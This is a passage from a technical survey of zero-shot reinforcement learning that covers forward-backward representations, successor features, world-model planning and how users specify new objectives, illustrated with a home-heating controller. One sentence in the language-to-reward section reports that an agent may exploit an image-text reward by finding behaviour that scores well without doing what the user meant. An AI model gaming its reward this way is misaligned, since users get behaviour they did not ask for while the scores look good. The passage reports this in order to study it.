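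The simplest method is goal-conditioned learning, which uses the target state itself as z. It needs no learned compression, but it only covers tasks where the goal is to reach a particular state.

With Hilbert representations, the agent first learns a map of the environment in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. The vector z is a direction on this map, and the agent is trained with rewards for moving in each direction. Given a new reward, the agent finds the direction whose rewards fit it best.

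Functional reward encodings learn the compression from examples. A neural network takes a set of states with their rewards, in any order, and condenses them into z. It trains on a mixture of made-up rewards: goal-reaching tasks, linear functions of the state and the outputs of randomly initialized neural networks. The designers then freeze this network and train a policy that takes z as an input. To give the agent a new task, a user gives the network some states labeled with their rewards. Because the compression can be nonlinear, it isn't limited to a fixed span as B is, but different rewards can still end up with the same z. How well the agent performs on a customer's reward depends on whether the made-up rewards were similar enough to it.

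Universal successor features are closer to FB. They extend successor features by taking z as an input, so one network predicts the features for every policy in the family. The designer or a separate learning method must still supply the basic features φ, and z still comes from linear regression. The resulting policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the predictions are exact.

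Touati and colleagues showed that F in an exact FB representation is a set of successor features, for features that are a rescaled version of B. The main difference is that FB learns F and B together from one loss. Learning the two parts separately can fail even when the features fully describe the state. A position (x, y) identifies every place in a maze, but weighted sums of x and y can only reward going farther in some direction, so they cannot express a goal in the middle. Of the ten ways of choosing features that Touati and colleagues tested, the only one that worked consistently was to learn features that change little from one state to the next but still distinguish states overall.

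Proto successor measures represent the successor measure of any policy as a weighted sum of shared basis functions plus a shared constant term, so only the weights differ between policies. Given a reward, the agent searches for the weights that give the highest return and keep every expected number of visits at zero or above. The method needs no made-up rewards during pretraining, but the agent has to solve a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, for each new task. With continuous actions, the method becomes a way to learn features for universal successor features.

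### A taxonomy of methods

Di Ventura and colleagues classify these methods by what they learn and how they train. Direct methods learn the value function, while compositional methods learn a component, such as a prediction of future visits, and combine it with the reward later. Pseudo reward-free methods train on made-up rewards, and reward-free methods train without rewards. FB's loss contains no reward, but FB counts as pseudo reward-free because each random z in training stands for a made-up task.

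| Method | What it learns | Training | How it finds a policy for a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned learning | Values (direct) | Pseudo reward-free | Uses the target state as z |
| Hilbert representations | Values (direct) | Pseudo reward-free | Fits a direction z to the reward |
| Functional reward encodings | Values (direct) | Pseudo reward-free | Encodes labeled states as z |
| Successor features with generalized policy improvement | Future features (compositional) | Reward-free | Compares stored policies |
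| Universal successor features | Future features (compositional) | Pseudo reward-free | Fits z by regression |
| Forward-backward representations | Future visits (compositional) | Pseudo reward-free | Averages r(s)B(s) |
| One-step FB | Future visits (compositional) | Reward-free | Averages r(s)B(s), then improves one policy once |
| Proto successor measures | Future visits (compositional) | Reward-free | Solves a linear program |

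No method is both direct and reward-free, since a value function cannot be learned without a reward. The methods in the table also trade computation during training against computation when the reward arrives. To guarantee an optimal policy, a method trained without rewards must search once it receives the reward, whereas a method that has already matched policies to made-up rewards can select one instantly. One-step FB needs neither made-up rewards nor a search, but it does not guarantee an optimal policy.

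Di Ventura and colleagues also divide each method's error into three parts. Reward error comes from compressing the reward, inference error from an imperfect way of turning the representation into a policy, and approximation error from imperfect learning. They calculated all three in the 104-state grid for successor features with stored policies, universal successor features and FB. The methods had similar total errors, but the sources differed. FB had no reward error, and inference error was the largest part of its total.

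FB does not preserve every reward. In the heating example, a two-number z loses Reward 2 entirely. The taxonomy classifies this loss as inference error because it comes from the inexact factorization. In the grid, a longer z reduced inference error but made F harder to learn, which increased approximation error. A developer therefore cannot make the agent handle every reward just by lengthening z.

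### Objectives that are not a sum of rewards

Some goals fall outside the problem FB solves, however long z is. Suppose the family wants the lights to go on and off unpredictably during the holiday, so that the house looks occupied. This goal depends on the overall pattern, so no single moment is right or wrong. If the reward for "on" is higher, the best policy leaves the lights on. If the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, including one that never switches the lights.

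*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) addresses objectives of this kind, which can be any differentiable function of the policy's distribution of visits. The ordinary return, the sum of visits times rewards, is a special case. Other examples are exploring as evenly as possible and matching the overall behavior of a person or another agent. Such goals may require random choices, but the policies in plain FB always pick the highest-scoring action. In an environment with one state and two actions, the best policy for even exploration chooses each action half of the time, but an FB family can satisfy all of its equations without containing that policy.

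Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) during training. After a rescaling, the length of z controls how random the policy is. At length 0, the policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and as the length approaches 1, it approaches the deterministic policy of ordinary FB. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, with exact training, the family of policies contains one arbitrarily close to the best for any differentiable utility.

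The theorem shows that a suitable z exists but gives no formula for it, so the agent has to search. In a small test environment, Bagatella and colleagues sampled 1,024 task vectors, estimated which states each policy would visit and kept the vector with the best predicted score. The estimates were more reliable when they trained a separate generative model to predict the visits, which adds computation to pretraining. With that model, soft FB scored 0.90 on even exploration, against 0.37 for ordinary FB, and both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. On a task with constraints, soft FB averaged 0.65 and ordinary FB scored 0, but the results varied so much across three training runs that the size of the gain is uncertain.

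On standard simulated robots, soft FB matched or exceeded ordinary FB on additive rewards when the entropy bonus was small. The full guarantee requires an infinitely long z and a policy network that can represent any distribution of actions, so a practical agent covers a narrower set of behaviors. Bagatella and colleagues have not yet determined which behaviors that set includes.

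## How does an agent with a world model replan for a new reward?

The agents in the previous two sections learn their policies before they receive the new reward. An agent with a world model can search for actions that earn the reward after receiving it, so it can behave in ways that no stored policy would.

### The planning loop

A planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon, H. At every step it goes through the same routine:

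1. It proposes many sequences of H actions.
2. It uses the world model to predict the state after each action, feeding each prediction into the next.
3. It scores the predicted states with the current reward function and adds up the scores.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what actually happened and starts again.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after every action lets the agent correct for surprises, such as a window that somebody left open. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) writes the search as

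a* = argmax Σᵢ R(sₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ), with each next state drawn from P(s, a)

where the sum runs over the steps up to the horizon. The dynamics P and the reward R are separate terms, so the agent can replace R and keep P.

A heating controller that decides every quarter-hour whether to fire the boiler has 16 possible plans for the next hour, few enough to check them all. It has 4,096 for the next three hours and about 8 × 10²⁸ for the next day, so most planners check only a sample. One common method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), tries random variations on a plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. For games and other problems with a few distinct actions, Monte Carlo tree search extends the most promising sequences one action at a time.

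### The same predictions under two rewards

Successor features could not handle the holidaying family's frozen pipes because neither feature in that example measured the pipes. Suppose a world model predicts the temperature next to the pipes, which is now 0 degrees. It predicts that the temperature will rise by 1 degree for each quarter-hour with the boiler on and fall by 1 degree for each quarter-hour with it off. The pipes freeze below 0. The table scores three of the 16 possible one-hour plans, without discounting, under the holiday reward (−0.3 for each quarter-hour of gas) and under a reward that also gives −1 for each quarter-hour with frozen pipes.

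| Plan | Predicted temperatures | Gas only | Gas and frozen pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off throughout | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0 | −4 |
| On, off, off, off | 1, 0, −1, −2 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| On, off, on, off | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The agent leaves the boiler off under the holiday reward and fires it under the new one. None of the other 13 plans does better under either reward. The predicted temperatures for each plan are the same under both rewards. The agent succeeds only because its model predicts the temperature of the pipes.

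### Scoring a reward on learned states

Many world models learn from camera images. Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, so these models usually compress each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict the next latent state instead. None of these numbers is labeled "temperature of the pipes", so an owner cannot apply a reward formula directly to them.

The simplest solution is to specify the goal as an image. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained an encoder h, which turns an observation into a latent state, and a predictor that gives the next latent state ẑ after each action. The planner then looks for the actions with the lowest cost:

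Cost = Σₜ ‖h(goal) − ẑₜ‖

The planning objective adds up the distances between the goal and the predicted states. During training, the predictor learns to match the encoder's latent states. It could do so perfectly if the encoder gave every observation the same latent state, so Sobal and colleagues added loss terms that keep the latent states spread out and allow the action to be recovered from two successive states.

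When the new reward doesn't describe a target image, the agent needs a way to compute it from the world model's predictions. One approach, which goes back to Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020), is to label old data with the new reward and train a reward predictor on it. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) avoids the extra training by having the model predict a few named quantities, such as the agent's coordinates, and computing the reward from those alone. If the goal is the cell in column 3 and row 5, the expected reward is the predicted probability that the agent is in column 3 times the predicted probability that it is in row 5. The owner can move the goal by changing the column and row numbers.

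This model was trained on one task in each of five environments, which were four mazes made of four rooms and the box-pushing game Sokoban. In the test, the goal moved to the opposite room or the opposite side of the board, and the agent planned with the new reward without further learning. It solved 75.6 percent of the test episodes. A version that saw the true coordinates in only a few places during training solved 69.6 percent, and the same planner with a perfect simulator solved 79.3 percent. Most failures therefore came from the search, which could examine only 256 possibilities per step. In the largest maze, the agent solved 89 percent of the easy tasks, 11 percent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, where it started farthest from the goal.

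Tamassia and colleagues also tried to adapt DreamerV3, a prominent agent that trains its policy on experience imagined by a world model. They relabeled its old data and trained a new reward predictor and a new policy, but the adapted agent failed nearly everywhere. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DreamerV3, because it had no named coordinates to learn from and had not reliably learned the original task in two of the five environments. Their own method, like successor features, requires the designer to choose the right quantities in advance.

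### The old value estimate

Many planners lack the computing power to look far enough ahead. At six in the morning on a working day, a heating controller with a one-hour horizon would predict four quarter-hours of gas use and no benefit, because nobody gets up until seven. Firing the boiler for that hour scores −1.11 (with γ = 0.95), so the agent would leave it off every morning. It would have to look at least six quarter-hours ahead for the benefit of a warm house at breakfast to outweigh the gas used.

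A designer can add a learned estimate of the return from the last predicted state onward instead of lengthening the horizon. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes how TD-MPC, a widely used planning agent, learns this estimate alongside its world model. In the heating example, a warm house at seven is worth 6.73, or 5.48 when discounted back to six, so firing now scores 5.48 − 1.11 = 4.37. This is the Q-value from the first section.

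Suppose the family goes on holiday, and the owner replaces the reward but not the value estimate. The planner now counts only gas within the hour it plans over, but beyond that hour it still adds 5.48 for a warm breakfast. Firing again scores 4.37, against 1.55 for waiting until seven, so the agent heats an empty house. Transition predictions carry over to a new reward, but a value estimate learned for the old one does not. Nor does a learned reward predictor like the one in TD-MPC, though an owner can replace it with a formula if the reward can be computed from the model's states.

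Dropping the value estimate limits the planner to a short horizon again. *TACTIC* (2026), which uses touch and vision to control a robot arm, reports 6 successes in 10 maze trials with a value estimate and 2 in 10 without, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few trials. TACTIC's value estimate takes the goal as an input, so it can change with the goal. Successor features or a forward-backward representation could in principle provide a value estimate that adapts to any reward they can express. The planner would use its world model for the next few steps and compute the value of the last state from the new task vector.

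### Models that keep only what one reward needs

Even the transition predictions may not carry over from a model trained for a single reward. MuZero, the DeepMind system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plans with a model that outputs only its own internal state, the reward, the value and a recommended policy. Its training does not require the internal state to match or reconstruct anything the agent observes.

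Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can be enough. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set. A model with limited capacity can then leave out everything that doesn't affect those updates.

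Suppose the heating agent can also open a cellar vent that doesn't affect the rooms above. Opening the vent brings the cellar to −5 degrees, and closing it brings the cellar to 5 degrees. Both outcomes have the same value under the working-day reward, so a model that swaps them is value equivalent to the real house. The pipes run through the cellar, so if the owner then adds the penalty for frozen pipes, an agent planning with this model would open the vent.

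Training on more policies and functions rules out more of these models. Grimm and colleagues proved that with m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different functions, the space of equivalent models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the grid-world with 104 states and four actions, transition tables have 42,848 dimensions before any restriction. Four policies and ten functions can leave up to 39,104. The bound reaches zero only with four policies and 104 functions, which leaves just the true model. A model that must work for every reward must therefore be an accurate model of the environment.

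*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well MuZero's model predicts returns outside the agent's usual behavior. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game *Breakout*. The predictions were accurate over a few steps, but the errors grew with the horizon and were larger for action sequences that the agent rarely chose. MuZero normally reduces the effect of these errors by using its learned policy to decide which actions to search first. When the researchers removed this guidance and the learned value estimates, planning worked to some extent on the pole and failed completely in the other two environments. With a perfect model, the same unguided search did much better on the pole.

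He et al. did not test new rewards, but their result suggests that MuZero would be hard to retarget. Its learned policy would guide the search back toward the old task, while a search without that policy would rely on predictions that are inaccurate for unfamiliar behavior. The problem may be smaller for successors such as EfficientZero, which, according to Murphy, also trains the model to predict its own next latent state. He et al. caution that their conclusions may not extend to methods with additional training objectives.

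### Planning compared with zero-shot selection

Sobal and colleagues compared their planner with five methods that learn policies from data without rewards. Four were goal-conditioned, and the fifth was HILP, the Hilbert-representation method from the previous section. The agent was a point that had to move through a door from one room to another, and each method learned from 3 million transitions.

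With good data, HILP reached its goal in 100 percent of attempts, the four goal-conditioned methods in 86 to 96 percent, and the planner in 79.6 percent. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the planner benefits less from good trajectories because it learns only how the environment works, not how to act. When they removed every trajectory that passed through the door, HILP stayed at 100 percent, while the planner fell to 34.4 percent and the goal-conditioned methods to between 8 and 26 percent. When data were scarce, the planner did better than the other methods, succeeding in almost 50 percent of attempts after a few thousand transitions.

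For a new task, Sobal and colleagues had the agent run away from a pursuer that always took the shortest path to it. They reversed the sign of the planner's cost, so that the planner looked for states far from the pursuer, and reversed the direction z in HILP. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. The goal-conditioned methods could not be tested on this task because they can only reach states. This shows retargeting without retraining, but only on one task in a simple environment, and the comparison did not include forward-backward representations.

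The planner's clearest advantage was in mazes with new layouts. After training on as few as five layouts, it could navigate new ones, while the other methods failed as the layouts became less familiar. This test changed the environment rather than the reward, so the result goes beyond retargeting, but it still matters to a customer who wants one robot to do several jobs in several buildings.

Zhu and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with a model-based baseline, COMBO. COMBO trains a policy inside a learned model for each new reward, so it needs more work per task than a planner but uses the same kind of predictions. It scored higher than the forward-backward agent on all six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, for example 418 against 294 in one medium-sized maze. With a one-legged hopping robot, COMBO scored higher for hopping forward (982 against 452)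 but lower for hopping backward (194 against 269).

### Planning with robot arms

The largest recent experiments use goal images and real or realistic robot arms. V-JEPA 2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of robot data without task labels. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it could then plan for a robot arm it had no data from, without task-specific training or reward.

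A planner's success depends heavily on its predictor. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports results on 108 test cases in which a robot arm had to reach, pick, rotate or place something, with up to two intermediate goals given as images. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2 percent of them. Replacing only its predictor raised this to 58.3 percent, and the full Slot-JEPA design, which organizes its predictions around objects, reached 86.1 percent.

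*RoboJEPA* (2026) tested planning on physical robots, with a single image of the final result as the goal. Success rates rose with model size and generally fell as tasks became more complex, from grasping an object to picking it up and placing it elsewhere. To make the goal image, the researchers moved the robot through a predefined motion and put the object in its grip by hand. A customer would need an easier way to describe a job than staging the finished result.

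### Errors in the model

A world model makes a small error at each step, and the errors add up because each prediction builds on the previous one. If a heating model underestimates the heat loss by 0.1 degrees per quarter-hour, it is off by 0.4 degrees after an hour and 9.6 after a day. Frequent replanning helps because each new plan starts from the measured temperature, but it doesn't make the later steps of any plan more reliable.

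Zhu and colleagues designed their method to avoid this problem. It predicts successor features instead of single steps and picks the best outcome found in the data. In the smallest maze, COMBO scored 574 and the new method 593, but in the medium maze COMBO scored only 418 and the new method 631. COMBO did worst on goals far from the start, as expected if its errors accumulate. A long horizon still matters for the new method, because the loss its guarantee allows grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ).

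Searching also makes errors worse, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and that score is more likely to be an overestimate. If 1,000 plans are all worth 0 and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring plan will typically appear to be worth about 3.2. A more thorough search can make this worse by finding more overestimates. In the pole-balancing task, He and colleagues found that unguided search explored sequences with larger prediction errors than search guided by the learned policy.

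Tamassia and colleagues describe a version of this problem that arises when the reward changes. A model trained with few labels may mistake unfamiliar places for one of the labeled locations. If the new goal is that location, the planner will predict rewards where there are none. They reduced the risk by discouraging overconfident predictions during training. MOPO, another method in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, trains several models instead of one, and COMBO deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar behavior. This caution can also keep an agent from finding a good but unusual solution, which a new reward may require.

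### Computation at every step

A planner must search every time it acts, while a zero-shot agent only runs a network. In the two-room environment, Sobal and colleagues' planner took 13.44 seconds for a 200-step episode, or about 67 milliseconds per step. A goal-conditioned policy took 0.12 seconds for the whole episode, and HILP's policy would take the same time because its network has the same structure.

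Planning in latent space is already much faster than planning by predicting full images. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pixels. Sixteen seconds would be fast enough for a heating controller that acts every 15 minutes, but it is too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling cup, let alone a humanoid keeping its balance.

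A developer can cut planning time by searching less often, over a shorter horizon or among fewer plans, but each change makes the agent more likely to miss a good plan. Sobal and colleagues also suggest training a fast policy on the planner's choices. That policy would serve only the rewards or goals it was trained on, so the developer would have to train again whenever a customer wanted a different one.

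## How is a new objective communicated to the agent?

Someone has to give an agent its objective, whether it plans or selects a stored policy. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that a user can prompt one trained forward-backward (FB) agent with a reward function, a goal state or a single demonstration. Other systems accept ordinary language. Most of these inputs are converted into the same kind of task vector z, so they differ mainly in what the user has to supply and what information the conversion loses. A planner doesn't need z, but it does need a way to score the states it predicts, which raises the same questions about user input and lost information.

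### Rewards for example states

If the user can write the reward as a formula, a computer can apply it to thousands of stored states at almost no cost. Otherwise, a person or a sensor has to give each state a number. With successor features, the agent then finds the weights that best reproduce these labels:

z = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s)r(s)]

The second factor measures how strongly each feature correlates with reward, and the first corrects for features that overlap or have large values. FB needs only the average of r(s)B(s), because training keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and on a common scale.

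That average is correct only if the labeled states resemble the training data. An owner who labeled only January days would give cold weather too much weight. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, use a correction for this case:

z = C · E′[B(s)B(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E′[r(s)B(s)]

E′ is an average over the labeled states, and C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the training data. If z has 50 numbers, C has 2,500 entries, so the agent can store C and discard the training data.

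Touati and colleagues used 10,000 reward labels per task, and Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, describe 50,000 as standard practice. At five seconds per label, a person would need about 14 hours to produce 10,000 labels and 69 hours to produce 50,000. Most experiments avoid this work because a simulator computes the rewards. Rupf and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may be proprietary, and that judging success from a single camera image is neither simple nor cheap.

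Even a large sample can miss the states that matter most. If the pipes freeze in one quarter-hour out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 states has a 37 percent chance of containing none with frozen pipes. The agent's reward would then leave out frozen pipes, even if the owner labeled every state correctly.

### Rewards collected while acting

Rupf and colleagues replaced the labeled dataset with interaction. Their agent starts with no information about the reward. At each step it chooses a z, takes one action and receives one reward, and it then repeats the regression with all the rewards so far. It also keeps a set C of task vectors that are still compatible with those rewards, and it chooses the next z optimistically:

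zₜ = argmax_z max_{w ∈ C} w · ψ(sₜ, z)

The product w · ψ is the return policy z would earn if w were the true task vector. The agent therefore picks the policy that would earn the most under the most favorable task vector still consistent with the evidence.

Suppose the heating agent has its two original features, one for warm rooms while somebody is up and one for burning gas, and the household rates every quarter-hour. The agent fires the boiler at five in the morning and receives −0.3. Nobody was up, so this rating determines the weight of gas but not the weight of warm rooms. Warm rooms could still be worth a lot, so the agent heats the house for breakfast. If the household doesn't care about warm rooms, the agent learns this from the ratings within a morning and stops heating for breakfast.

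The researchers tested the method with FB agents on four tasks for each of three simulated bodies. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the same agents using a z computed from 50,000 labeled states. The method therefore finds a good z quickly, but the comparison doesn't include agents trained for the task. The added computation was small, at 3.6 milliseconds per step against 0.8 for running the policy alone.

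The agent still received a reward at each of the 5,000 steps. A variant asks for a reward only when the answer would narrow the set C enough. On the easier tasks, this variant needed about a tenth as many reward labels for the same performance, but it took more episodes to collect a given number of them. A heating controller that acts every quarter-hour would take 52 days to complete 5,000 steps, though an agent with two features should need far fewer steps than one with 50.

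Because the agent keeps updating z, it can also follow a reward that changes. When a walking robot's target speed changed mid-episode, the agent tracked the new speed better if it gave older rewards less weight. If it discounted them too quickly, it never became certain enough and could settle on poor behavior.

The guarantee for this method covers a version that changes z once per episode. If the successor features are exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the total shortfall over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the length of z, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. If either condition fails, some shortfall per episode can remain however long the agent continues. When tested on rewards the features could not fully express, the method did somewhat worse on some tasks than using the labeled dataset, because it relies on the features both to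 choose its experience and to interpret it.

An agent that learns its objective by acting may have to make mistakes first. In a maze with a reward in one cell, the agent explored the whole maze before it settled in that cell. This is harmless in simulation, but a heating agent could learn the penalty for frozen pipes only by letting them freeze.

### Goal states

A goal state is the easiest objective to convert into a task vector z. The user supplies one state g, and an FB agent sets z = B(g). Touati and colleagues did this in their maze tasks instead of using the 10,000 reward labels.

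A single goal state cannot express a trade-off, such as how much gas a warm house is worth. It also doesn't specify how quickly the agent should reach that state or what it should avoid on the way. The user can subtract the vector of a state to avoid, but must then choose how much weight to give it, which is the hard part of writing a reward.

A full state can also be too specific a goal. A state of the house includes the hour, the weather and who is up, none of which the agent controls. If the owner picks a warm house on a mild April morning as the goal, the mild weather becomes part of z. Exact goals can be hard to reach, too. In their maze task, Rupf and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area to fill a whole cell because the simulated robot had trouble reaching the exact point during online learning.

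### Demonstrations

Some jobs are easier to show than to describe. Pirotta and colleagues turn a demonstration into a reward and then into a task vector. Let ρₑ(s) be the share of the demonstration spent in state s, and ρ(s) the share of the training data in that state. The reward is ρₑ(s)/ρ(s), which is high where the expert spends more time than the data do and 0 where the expert never goes. The FB formula then gives

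z = Σ ρ(s) · (ρₑ(s)/ρ(s)) · B(s) = Σ ρₑ(s)B(s)

The training distribution cancels, so z is the average of B over the states in the demonstration. The agent doesn't need the expert's actions.

The tests covered 21 tasks in a maze and with three simulated bodies, using one demonstration per task from an expert agent. Averaging took less than five seconds and reached 68.8 percent of the expert's return. The best conventional method, which trained a new agent for each demonstration, reached 70.0 percent and took about seven hours. The experts had already trained on each task's reward in the same simulated body, so their demonstrations were close to ideal. A customer would have to steer the robot through the job some other way, and the demonstration would probably be less clean.

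The average discards the order of the states. This did little harm in the experiments because the states included speeds, so a state from a run looks different from a state from a walk. Where order matters more, Pirotta and colleagues suggest training B on pairs of successive states.

Averaging also assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy. In the clock example, if a demonstrator goes back and forth between 12 and 4 by way of 1, 2 and 3, the agent fails in the same way as it does with two goals at 12 and 4. It goes to 2 and stays there.

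Alternatively, the agent can follow the recording step by step, setting z at each moment to the embedding of the state ten steps ahead. This method reached 76.6 percent of the expert's return and can reproduce behavior that changes over time, such as a sequence of yoga poses. But it only copies one recording, cannot continue past the end and produces no policy that the owner could reuse from other states. Its small lead over other methods disappeared when the agent started from different states than the expert.

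### Language turned into a demonstration

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, let the user type a request and convert it into a demonstration that an FB agent can imitate. The conversion has three steps:

1. **Imagine.** A video model generates a short clip of the agent's body doing what the text describes. It learned from unlabeled recordings of that body, with the help of an existing model that links video to text.
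2. **Project.** The generated frames may show impossible poses, so the system replaces each one with the most similar real frame from the agent's own data. It compares short runs of frames, because a single image doesn't show speed, and looks up the recorded body state behind each match.
3. **Imitate.** The system averages the embeddings of these states, as in the previous method, and uses the result as z.

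The FB agent, RLZero, needs no labeled examples or further training. The researchers tested it on 25 prompts, such as "walk like a human" and "cartwheel", across four simulated bodies, with five runs per prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can process images, compared each result with that of a base agent trained for the same prompt. RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons (83.2 percent). GenRL, which trains a new policy inside a world model for each prompt, won 96 (76.8 percent). RLZero took about 25 seconds per prompt, while GenRL took three to five hours.

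The gap of eight wins is small, and a win only means that the behavior looked better than a weak baseline's, so the speed result is more convincing. The language model is also an imperfect judge. Sikchi and colleagues cite research in which such judgments correlated with human preferences at up to 79.3 percent. Their other measure, how closely the behavior matched the generated video, favors RLZero because its z optimizes nearly the same thing.

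A user can supply a video instead of typing the objective. RLZero beat a method that trained a separate policy for each clip in 80 percent of comparisons on a two-dimensional stick figure and in all comparisons on a three-dimensional humanoid. The clips were from YouTube or AI-generated, and showed people, animals and cartoons.

RLZero can fail at either of its first two steps. The video model is small, and its output depends on how the user words the prompt. The image matching sometimes relies on the background, and it can confuse the walking robot's head with its legs because they look alike. These failures are easy to spot because the owner can watch the generated video and the matched frames before the agent moves. The researchers also trained a small network to convert text directly into z, which removes the video that a person could check. Its win rate on the walking robot was 65.7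 percent, against 91.4 percent for the full method.

Video works well for requests about visible movement but less well for "keep the house warm, unless gas is expensive today", because a short clip of a warm house looks the same at any gas price.

### Language turned into a reward

A language model can also write the reward as code. Given the request "warm when we're up, but don't waste gas", it might produce the working-day reward from the heating example, with its penalty of 0.3 for each quarter-hour of gas. The request doesn't include the 0.3, so the language model has to supply it, but the owner can see it in the code and change it. The code can label as many states as the agent needs, but it can only refer to quantities that the agent or its simulator measures.

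Another approach uses a model that links images to text and rewards each frame according to how well it matches the request. The owner has no formula to read. Sikchi and colleagues used several versions of this approach as baselines, one of which was the base agent in their comparisons. The other versions won 40 to 51 percent of comparisons against it, and each prompt required a newly trained policy. They also warn that an agent may exploit such a reward by finding behavior that scores well without doing what the user meant.

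### Robots that take instructions directly

A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and a sentence and produces the robot's movements, without computing a separate task vector. It is trained on many demonstrations paired with instructions. A customer can type a new instruction, but the network may complete its training tasks without using the sentence.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction reduced success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. A model could achieve this by understanding language well or by ignoring it. When the researchers left the instruction empty, one leading model,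 OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on the tasks that involve different objects. They then named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to reach for the original object.

Later work suggests that this depends on the training scenes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar test of OpenVLA-OFT over 21,350 episodes. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the same scene supports ten goals, so the robot needs the instruction. In another, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the instruction adds no information. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction where the layout of the scene predicted the task. The training data may encourage ignoring the instruction, as *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit which found that fewer than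 2 percent of the instructions in such datasets were linguistically unique.

Another model, π0, depends more on the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0's average success rate was 26.25 percent when every instruction was replaced with "do something", compared with 94.2 percent with normal instructions in Fei and colleagues' tests. It succeeded 2.2 percent of the time in the scene with ten possible goals and 43.4 percent on the object tasks. A method for steering π0 raised the average to 62.5 percent and the object tasks to 96.2 percent with the same "do something" instruction. This helps a robot cope with a garbled instruction, but it doesn't show that the robot would follow a different one, because a robot that completes a task without being told what it is must be inferring the task from the scene.

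Newer models handle changed conditions better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus averages of 84.6 percent for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 71.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. These averages mostly measure resistance to visual changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the highest LIBERO-Plus average, 85.31 percent, ranked only fourth on a separate test of reworded instructions. Neither test would detect a robot that ignores language, because rewording doesn't affect such a robot. To test whether a robot can follow a new instruction, a tester has to change the requested task while keeping the scene the same.

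In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural*, a high-level planner interprets the user's request and passes its own steps to the controller that moves the arm, so changes in the user's wording never reach the controller. If those steps are in plain words, an overseer could read them before the robot acts, although this doesn't guarantee that the controller will follow them.

### Precision, effort and checking

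The channels that ask least of the user tend to leave more of the objective unspecified.

| Channel | Precision | Effort for the user | How a person can check the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward formula or code | Exact trade-offs, if the features can express them | Writing a formula, or reading one that a language model wrote | Read the formula |
| Labeled states | Approximate, and may miss rare states | Hours, if a person labels thousands of states | Spot-check the labels |
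| Rewards while acting | Similar to labeled states after a few episodes | Rating the agent's behavior | Review the ratings, but only after the agent has acted |
| Goal state | A definite end point without trade-offs | Choosing or staging one state | Look at the state |
| Demonstration | Includes accidental details; averaging loses the order | Performing the job once | Replay the recording |
| Language through video | Limited by the video model and the image matching | Typing a sentence | Watch the video and the matched frames |
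| Direct instruction | Depends on whether training made the instruction necessary | Typing a sentence | Read the sentence, then swap it and see whether the behavior changes |

Because the conversion into z can drop part of a request, a person should check the result too. With an FB agent, a computer can score thousands of stored states by z · B(s) and list the highest and lowest. This check needs no labeled rewards for comparison, so it works whether z came from labels, a goal, a demonstration or a sentence. In the clock example, the list would show 2 at the top, though the demonstrator only passed through it, and the owner could correct the mistake before the agent moved. A vision-language-action model has no separate z to score, so its owner has to test it by giving it different orders.

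## How close do zero-shot agents come to agents trained for the task?

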